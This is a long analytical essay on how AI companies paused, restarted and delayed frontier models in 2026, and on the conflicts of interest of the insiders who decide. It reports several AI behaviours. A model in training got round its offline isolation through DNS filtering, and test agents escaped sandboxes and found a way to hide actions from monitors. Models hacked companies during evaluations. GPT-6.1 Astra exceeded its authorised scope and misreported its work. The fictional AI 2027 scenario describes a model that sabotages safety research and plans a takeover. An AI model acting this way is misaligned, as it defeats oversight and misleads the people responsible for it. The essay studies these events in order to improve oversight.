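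OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August. Four days after it restarted, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards. Anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to object to the restart would therefore have had to do so before seeing the final assessment of Astra. The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules, which allow development at the Critical level once adequate safeguards are in place.

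### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It was supposed to work offline, but Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes how it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, to ask an outside chatbot a question.

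OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Yet the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI found that an automatic stop had failed, which confused the staff who were responding. The episode did little harm, but a model can do a lot in two and a half hours, and a decision to pause is only effective if staff can carry it out.

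OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Of all the pauses in 2026, this one affected automated research most directly, because a model without tools can still answer questions but can't run experiments or edit the code for the next model. Researchers could presumably keep using less capable models, so the pause may have worked like a temporary rollback to those models.

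OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To test these safeguards, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and gave the agents code and hints. Some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

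The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's statement that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. This doesn't rule out a difficult escape, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. It may be a reasonable standard, since no large computer system is free of flaws, but it relies heavily on the monitors and on how quickly people respond to them. OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

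METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review gives a reason to want someone outside OpenAI to check the fixes, but it doesn't show that OpenAI resumed training with a known hole in its monitoring, because it took place earlier in the year and was separate from the September pause.

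OpenAI published an account of the September incident within five days, but it did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened. In the meantime, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought its most capable models were still idle. Even an outsider with the power to object to the restart would have needed another source of information to do so in time.

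Press accounts of the October restart do not name anyone who approved it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that the board's safety committee may oversee them. That wording does not establish whether either body considered the restart.

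There is a good case for letting OpenAI make this decision quickly. Its staff knew the systems, and they found and fixed real faults in 11 days. Waiting months for outside approval would have made the pause much longer. But an outside reviewer could have checked only whether the automatic stop now worked and whether the particular escape routes were closed. That is a much smaller job than studying the whole company, and OpenAI could have asked for it while its own tests were running.

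### The release OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to make public in October. Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident. Testers had found that Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had and hadn't done.

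Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said OpenAI wants a model to persist when a task becomes difficult, and Astra did this better than earlier models. But she added that a model that persists through every difficulty may also try to get past deliberate restrictions.

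OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the product of pretraining, for further training. Because pretraining is so expensive, developers often keep its result and repeat only the later stages, which shape the model's behaviour. To fix GPT-6.1 Astra this way, OpenAI would have to make it respect limits without making it give up too easily.

Jain explained the decision publicly, but neither CBS News nor Mint identifies who made it. OpenAI also didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain told reporters that development inside the company should be safe too, but described the "extremely high bar" as the one for models that go to users. For automated research, models used inside the company may need the higher bar. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is an annoyance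 to a customer who can check the result, but if it is helping to train a successor, it could put hidden errors into the next model.

OpenAI hasn't published a threshold for these decisions, so outsiders also can't check whether it applies the same standard from one model to the next. It had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, since a simulation isn't the same as ordinary use and the newer model did worse on honesty.

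### Anthropic's pauses and delays

Anthropic's summer pauses also followed break-ins. On 30 July it announced that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found three organisations that Claude had hacked. On 31 August it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. To its credit, Anthropic found the break-ins itself, though it knew what to look for from OpenAI's earlier disclosure.

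In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described what Anthropic had done about this. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He wanted development to slow down enough to make that possible.

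Anthropic's main step was to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Of these steps, the delay to internal deployment most directly limits what a new model can do for Anthropic's research. The word "full" suggests that some staff could use the model in the meantime.

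Anthropic still had recent models to sell during the hold on releases, because it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Tech Trenches describes the hold as covering some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays".

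Anthropic did say how it was using the time. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Much of this work also protects the models from theft, which is a different problem from misbehavior by the models. The work on misalignment included better training environments and data, and a new check on whether major changes to training methods would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

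Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any incident or credible concern about one, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfied. The claim about outsiders is probably too strong, because Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, who could presumably check when a training run began. Tech Trenches itself accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in its stock-market filing would carry legal risk. The second claim is harder to answer, because evaluators can't confirm that Anthropic has met a standard if the standard is Anthropic's own satisfaction.

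Amodei also promised, more generally, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours pausing AI research, used a model of AI development to estimate how much Anthropic's delay to its training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small largely because research continues while the training run waits, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

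Amodei had called the same six weeks very substantial. He and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive. A delay can use up much of a company's lead and barely change that date. Lifland's figure comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, so the exact number of days matters less than the reason for it.

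Using the same model, Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with capability research would slow automation more than the pretraining delay, because the wait applies to each new model and the pretraining delay happens only once. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of rapid automation, Lifland estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

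The wait gives staff time to test a model before it joins the research, which could have helped the company in the opening example. However, it ends after 14 days whatever the tests have found. If the tests found something worrying on day 13, somebody at Anthropic would have to decide separately to keep the model out of capability research.

### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the firm running the test. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns. He cited the delay to show that a company can hold back its own model when it needs to, and suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The delay is a fair example of restraint, but his argument depends on each company choosing to hold back, and at Meta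 nobody can overrule Zuckerberg if he chooses not to.

Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it found credentials in a public repository. According to KTVU, Google disclosed this after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Twelve days after the disclosure, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted initial access, a precaution that does not change the schedule for building the next model.

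The companies responded differently to the same kind of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training, Meta delayed a model, and Google kept announcing new ones. Some of the difference may be justified, since guessing a password is less alarming than finding an unknown flaw and coordinating hundreds of agents. But no common rule linked the severity of a break-in to the kind of pause that followed, so the consequences depended on which company's model had broken in.

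### Who could have prevented a restart?

| What stopped | What prompted it | How it ended or can end | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some OpenAI work on Astra | Signs of Critical cyber ability | Each activity meets new security requirements | 7 August |
| OpenAI's deployment-focused reinforcement learning | Hugging Face breach and early findings on Astra | After two weeks; largest run restarted on 28 August | 18 August |
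| Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI was confident in its new safeguards | Pause by 25 September; restart on 23 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | A model meets OpenAI's bar for release | 28 September |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Followed break-ins during evaluations | Training environments paused for several weeks | 31 August |
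| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | 26 October, then 30 November |
| Use of new Anthropic models in capability research | A precaution against runaway self-improvement | 14 days pass | 30 November |

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining without waiting for an incident was better in one respect, because a pause that follows an incident comes too late to prevent it. But an incident gives a company something specific to fix. After 20 September, OpenAI could ask whether a model could still get past the DNS filter and whether the automatic stop worked. In January, Anthropic instead has to judge whether its security and alignment are good enough in general, which is a much vaguer question and easier to settle in favour of starting.

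OpenAI's test in September was also clearer afterwards than at the time. When the company announced the pause, it promised to wait until it was confident, but it didn't describe the actual tests until three weeks after it had resumed. A company that chooses and reports its tests this way can be honest and still, without noticing, settle on a standard it has already met.

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's Trust are the bodies outside management best placed to block a restart, but reports on the October restart and the November delay don't mention either one voting. METR and Redwood Research could look for faults and publish what they found, and government testers could warn about a model, but the companies were free to go ahead anyway.

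Giving an outsider a veto over restarts could discourage companies from pausing. Many of the pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and an executive with doubts about a model might not pause if that meant giving up the decision to resume. One way to avoid this is to have incidents trigger the outside review, rather than pauses. A company whose model escaped onto the internet would then face review whether or not it had stopped work.

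Anthropic could make a smaller change by publishing, before January, the security and alignment results it wants to see before pretraining begins. It would still make the decision, but its evaluators, directors and shareholders could tell whether it had met its conditions or changed them.

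## What conflicts of interest do insiders have?

The people who will decide in January whether Anthropic starts training its next model own shares in the company, and so do most of the colleagues who will advise them. This is a conflict of interest, because they must judge a danger to other people while having a personal stake in the answer. Someone with a conflict can still judge honestly, but evidence about a suspect model is usually unclear, which leaves room for that person's interests to influence the judgement.

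Money is only one of these interests. Insiders may also need revenue to pay for computers they have already ordered, fear a rival, or have a career that depends on the model. They may believe that their company is the safest one to lead, or want the power that advanced AI would bring. A remedy for one of these conflicts often does not fix another. Most of the figures come from Anthropic because it had to disclose its finances when it sold shares to the public. Its conflicts are not known to be worse than its rivals'.

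### Shares

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at that price (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The promise is "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). A founder who kept the promise would still have about $4 billion.

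The pledge weakens the founders' personal motive, but by less than 80%, because the size of the gift depends on the share price. A founder who hopes to spend $16 billion on curing diseases has a good reason to want the share price to stay high. That reason is more admirable than wanting to be rich, but it is still a reason to oppose a pause if the pause would lower the price.

Employees also have a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee was set to be worth over $40 million, and at least 400 early hires $100 million or more. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, but according to KSL, many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The January decision falls inside that period. If Anthropic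 extended its delay and the share price fell, many employees would lose money just before they were free to sell. Investors might not care about a few more weeks, but an employee who is worried about a model now has an unusually strong reason to hope the worry is mistaken.

### Spending that needs revenue

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it from the third quarter. Four quarters like the third would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than that year's commitments alone. Most of the cloud contracts can't be cancelled, and thezvi quotes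 a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause. But Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company told investors that new models increase customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Its quarter-on-quarter revenue growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, Dina reports.

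Anthropic could still afford to pause for several months. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it expected about $79 billion more from the share offering. It could pay the coming year's commitments out of these savings. But it can't afford to stop growing for years, because much of the remaining bill runs until 2045. The financial pressure to resume therefore grows the longer a pause lasts, which is a problem if a serious fault takes a long time to fix.

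### Fear of rivals

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that rivals would build the dangerous system anyway, so a careful company that stopped alone would only give them the lead.

Rivals' behaviour can change, though. OpenAI representatives said in September that they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google. A leader that continues also helps the companies behind it, since they can copy much of what it does. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. On that estimate, a dangerous ability that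 Anthropic's models gain in January could be freely available by early summer.

The bigger problem is that every company can make the same argument. If three companies each think the other two are careless, all three continue, even if each would prefer that all of them stopped. The argument also includes no level of danger at which a company should stop. It is most convincing for a company with a short lead over a rival that takes fewer precautions, and weak for a company already behind. It would be much weaker if the companies could reach an agreement.

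Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on the activity it might need to pause. Thezvi reads the S-1 as saying that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic also warned in the filing that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned models could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them.

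Lawyers write these sections to protect a company from lawsuits and list almost everything that could go wrong, so the sections are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers would do. Anthropic has now delayed pretraining by at least six weeks without any agreement from its rivals, so thezvi's conclusion from the filing that it would not slow down on its own was also too strong. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A delay long enough for a rival to overtake Anthropic would test that promise much better than six weeks does.

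### Careers, beliefs and power

An executive who has told the public that a model is safe will be embarrassed to say otherwise, and a researcher who spent two years building it may struggle to see its faults. Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. Junior staff have more ordinary fears, such as losing money. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees in their exit papers that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox reported it.

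Concern for reputation can also give insiders a reason to pause, especially at a company that markets itself on safety. This incentive is weaker when outsiders are unlikely to learn that someone ignored a warning, as with a model that the company uses only for its own research and that nobody outside has heard of.

Insiders' belief in their own company is harder to deal with, because it needn't be selfish. NDTV's *Anthropic's Shares Soar 34% On Market Debut, Valuation Hits $2 Trillion* reports that Amodei said at the listing that if Anthropic showed a company could make the right choices on safety and still succeed, "others in our industry will be inspired to do the same". He added that the aim was to improve the industry whether or not Anthropic was winning. Anyone who sincerely believes this will see losing the lead as bad for the public as well as for the company. Yet OpenAI's founders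 started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to lead, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Elon Musk started xAI because he distrusted both OpenAI and Google. These companies can't all be the safest one to lead, and people inside each are badly placed to compare them because they see their colleagues' care every day and their rivals' only from a distance.

Insiders may also want the power that advanced AI could give them. In a 2017 email later made public in a lawsuit, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Elon Musk that the structure he wanted could give him sole control of a system as capable as humans. They had similar doubts about Sam Altman's reasons for wanting to be chief executive. There is no good evidence that anyone in 2026 kept a research run going to gain power, but OpenAI's founders took this motive seriously in one another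 even in 2017, when AI was far less capable.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model shows how these interests can lead honest people to take risks the public would refuse. Suppose insiders who continue gain G if all goes well and lose L if it goes badly, which happens with probability p. If they pause, they lose R to rivals. G, L and R could be measured in billions of dollars.

Continuing brings them G with probability 1 − p and costs them L with probability p, so on average it is worth (1 − p)G − pL. Pausing is worth −R. They do better by continuing when

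(1 − p)G − pL > −R.

The left side is the same as G − p(G + L). Moving the terms around gives

p < (G + R) / (G + L).

The right side is the highest risk at which continuing still pays.

| Whose gains and losses | G | L | R | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, no rival | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Insiders, with a rival | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40% |
| Society, no loss from pausing | 20 | 1,980 | 0 | 1% |
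| Society, if a careless rival takes over | 20 | 1,980 | 180 | 10% |

Suppose everyone agrees that the suspect model in the opening example has a 5% chance of doing serious harm. The insiders continue, because their limit is 20%. Society would want a pause, because its limit is 1%. Nobody has lied or misread the evidence. Competition from a rival then doubles the insiders' limit to 40%, although the model is as dangerous as before.

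The insiders' limit is 20% rather than 1% because, in this example, they receive all of the gain but bear only about 4% of the loss. If they had a tenth of both society's gain and its loss (2 and 198), their limit would also be 1%. It is realistic to assume that insiders would bear a smaller share of the loss than of the gain in a big accident. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and according to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

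Society's R is zero in the third row because the sales one company loses mostly go to another. The fourth row shows the argument from competition. If a pause let a careless rival take over, and the result was a loss of 180 to society, then society too would accept a risk of up to 10%, and continuing at 5% would be right. The argument can therefore be correct, but it depends on the figure of 180, and insiders usually make that estimate.

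The model leaves out several things that matter:

- Nobody knows p, and the insiders estimate it. Their interests can lower the estimate as well as raise the limit.
- A pause lets staff find out whether the fault is real. The model counts only its cost, so it makes pausing look worse than it is, for insiders and society alike.
- The decision comes up again with every new model. Twenty separate risks of 1% add up to about an 18% chance that something goes wrong at least once.
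- The company can also continue with limits, or roll back to an earlier model.
- Many insiders care about other people. One who counted everybody's losses like their own would have society's limit and no conflict at all.

### The case for trusting insiders

Insiders can reasonably point to that last omission in their defence. In the worst outcomes they would die along with everyone else, so their L may be far larger than the value of their shares. But outsiders can bear the harm from smaller failures, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and another company had to deal with the intrusion.

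Even the risk of dying along with everyone else restrains insiders less than one might expect. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Both still work at a company that builds frontier models. They presumably think their work lowers the risk, and they may be right, but fear for their own lives hasn't led them to stop. An insider also stands to gain far more than a bystander, in money, influence and a place in history, so they might reasonably accept a personal risk that the bystander would not.

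Insiders also know the most, including which tests a model failed and which results looked odd, so a decision made without them would probably be worse. This is a strong reason to include them in the decision, but it doesn't follow that they should make the final call. A surgeon, for example, knows more about an operation than the patient does but still needs the patient's consent.

The best evidence in the insiders' favor is that they have given up money. OpenAI stopped training its best models and shelved a release, and Altman, citing safety, said it would not go public in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. That dispute wasn't about misalignment, but it shows that the company will accept a real commercial loss on principle.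 So far, though, the companies have only made sacrifices they could survive. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Some safety work needs little computing power, so this share doesn't measure effort, but it is small for a company that thinks the danger may be existential.

Critics of self-regulation often point to Boeing's 737 Max. Boeing's managers had reasons to want safe aircraft, since they and their families flew, and a crash could badly damage the company. But two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put pressure on Boeing's costs and schedule. Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the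 price of each plane for Southwest Airlines if pilots needed simulator training. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the regulator, which had left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees.

The Boeing comparison is a good answer to the claim that people who share a danger will avoid it. Boeing's staff made a series of smaller decisions under a deadline, each of which probably seemed tolerable, rather than choosing to risk a crash for money. But critics chose the case because it went wrong, and flying is very safe even though manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Those employees follow detailed outside rules, and the regulator can ground the aircraft. No one outside an AI company has comparable power over its internal research.

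### The charge that safety warnings are self-serving

Other critics say the reverse, that companies practise a form of regulatory capture by exaggerating the danger to get rules that suit them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear this way and of damaging start-ups. A month later, in response to Anthropic's report of an AI-run hacking campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic wanted to regulate open models out of existence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours regulation, told the US Senate in 2023 that badly designed rules could keep out small companies and achieve little else.

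The leading AI companies have a commercial motive to call for a slowdown. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that these companies "don't have huge moats" against cheaper rivals. He thinks many of their safety views are "very genuinely held", but warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, called the timing of the appeals to slow down "very suspicious", because Chinese open-weight models were then undercutting American prices. She also thinks the companies are truly worried about the risks.

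One way to test the charge is to ask whom each proposal would burden. OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would burden its competitors, so suspicion is reasonable. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. This would mainly slow companies at the frontier, including his own, though it could still help whichever company was ahead when the wait began by making it harder for the others to catch up. The California safety law that Anthropic supported in 2025 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups.

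Some critics think that the warnings helped to sell shares. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said that they seemed meant to win over investors before the listings and could build "a wall or a moat" around the largest companies. The timing is consistent with this view. Anthropic (2026) submitted its confidential draft for the share sale on 1 June, three days before it published its warning about AI building itself, and Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier came six weeks before the public filing. But the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in value in the two trading days after the essay, which makes it less likely that the essay was meant to raise share prices. Hindustan Times reports that shares recovered partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that pacing wouldn't mean less investment. Their reassurance also suggests that investors were willing to accept little slowing.

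A warning can be both self-serving and true. Sacks and LeCun also had interests, since Sacks invested in technology companies and LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away. The two accusations against insiders are compatible, because a company could want its rivals to slow down while keeping the right to decide for itself. Either accusation is a reason not to let the companies write the rules alone.

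### What would help with which interest?

Recusal, in which a person with a stake in a decision steps aside, works when only a few people have a stake. For example, a director who also worked for a chip supplier could sit out the vote. But almost everyone at Anthropic who understands the models owns shares, so recusing them all would remove the expertise. The company could instead let staff who own shares give evidence and make recommendations, and leave the final vote to people without shares.

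Independent directors could cast that vote. This would address the conflict of interest from owning shares, and the one from career concerns too if the directors didn't depend on the chief executive for their seats. Anthropic's Trust could choose such directors. Independence would help much less with the fear of rivals, because the directors would hear about rivals mainly from the executives.

Delayed pay would make staff think further ahead. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for years and recover money if misconduct came to light. An AI company could do something similar, but paying in shares might make matters worse, because staff would care about the share price for longer. It would be better to promise a fixed sum that staff would lose if they had hidden evidence of a fault but keep if the company paused. Delayed pay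 would be useless against the worst outcomes, because nobody would be alive to reclaim the money. The founders could also make their pledges irrevocable and hand the shares to a fund that sold them on a fixed schedule. Their wealth and their giving would then depend less on the share price during a pause.

None of these measures would reduce the $900.9 billion. To do that, Anthropic would need contracts that let it postpone payments or resell computing time during a safety pause. Amazon and Google might agree to this more readily than most suppliers, because they own nearly 15% and about 14% of Anthropic, respectively, and would lose a great deal if the company caused a disaster.

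Belief and the desire for power are the hardest conflicts of interest to address, because a person can have both without owning any shares. A company can limit the influence of belief by writing down, before it tests a model, which results would make it stop, and by giving the test results to someone who doesn't share its view of itself. Guarding against the desire for power requires dividing control, so that the people who run the research can't decide alone to continue it.

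## What can the deciders know, and when is retraining enough?

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), ten people vote on whether their company may keep using a model that might be working against it. The authors wrote the scenario to explore a forecast, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they say that much of it is guesswork. It can't show how a real model or committee would behave, but it describes in detail what evidence such a group might have and how its members might disagree about it.

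### The vote in *AI 2027*

A company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. The reader knows that Agent-4 is misaligned and intends to make its successor loyal to itself, but the people at OpenBrain don't know this.

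The safety team has two odd findings. An older model, Agent-3, discovers that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when it adds random noise to them. Noise normally makes a model worse, so perhaps Agent-4 was sabotaging the research and the noise interfered with the sabotage. Probes, which read patterns of activity inside a model, also suggest that copies of Agent-4 are often thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Either finding could be a quirk, but together they worry the team.

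The team wants to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system. Other staff answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the US government sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

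In one of the two endings of "AI 2027", the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the model's written rules and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the underlying fault. Agent-4 then builds the successor it had planned, and by the end of 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone.

In the other ending, two people have changed sides and the vote is 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who separately question frozen copies from different weeks about their research. The copies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models only after seeing these contradictions. According to a footnote, this was enough evidence for OpenBrain's leaders and would have been far more than enough for most people.

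The new evidence in this ending came from slowing down. The committee could not have had it when it voted, so a rule requiring proof before any slowdown would have prevented the committee from finding that evidence.

The least believable parts of the story may be that people catch Agent-4 and that it then gives in. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that people might very plausibly never catch such a model. One reader objected that a model in charge of security could have planted an escape route, let a rival steal it, or leaked embarrassing facts about committee members who wanted to stop. An author called this the best objection they had received, but replied that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, that an escape attempt could expose it, and that the committee might cut off the shared memory before Agent-4 heard about the decision. The last answer is doubtful,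 because staff would have to prepare and test the cut-off on systems that Agent-4 guards. The author accepted that the objection might make the slowdown ending less likely.

But the other half of the story is more ordinary and doesn't require a superhuman model. In it, people look at ambiguous evidence, fear a rival and choose a quick repair.

### Why real evidence can be just as unclear

A company normally learns about a model by testing it, reading its written reasoning and watching it work. Each of these has become harder to interpret.

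Models can often tell that they are being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says this ability grows with every generation, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. Stronger models more easily notice made-up data, tools that give inconsistent answers, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. OpenAI has found the problem even in simulations built from real, anonymised conversations, because the simulated tools can reveal that the conversation is a test.

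Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved worse in a safety test than in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. This is the reverse of the obvious fear, that a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. In the test, an agent meets a warning during a long task and should respect it. The models did worse there by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

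The models' guesses about the purpose of the test probably explain much of this. Infobae reports that in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, against 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in ordinary use. When they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they thought it tested whether they could resist malicious instructions planted in their material, a belief that gave them a reason to ignore the warning.

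Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change the success rate. Naming the evaluation's actual purpose raised the rate substantially, and naming a wrong purpose lowered it. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the researchers controlled what changed. The first comparison only roughly matches test cases with real ones, and it counts only the suspicions that a model wrote down. Six models are also a small sample.

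The test could lead someone deciding whether to pause to overestimate or underestimate the risk. The overall success rate was 46.1%, which looks alarming but partly reflects confusion about the task. A model that guessed the purpose correctly every time could look much safer than it is.

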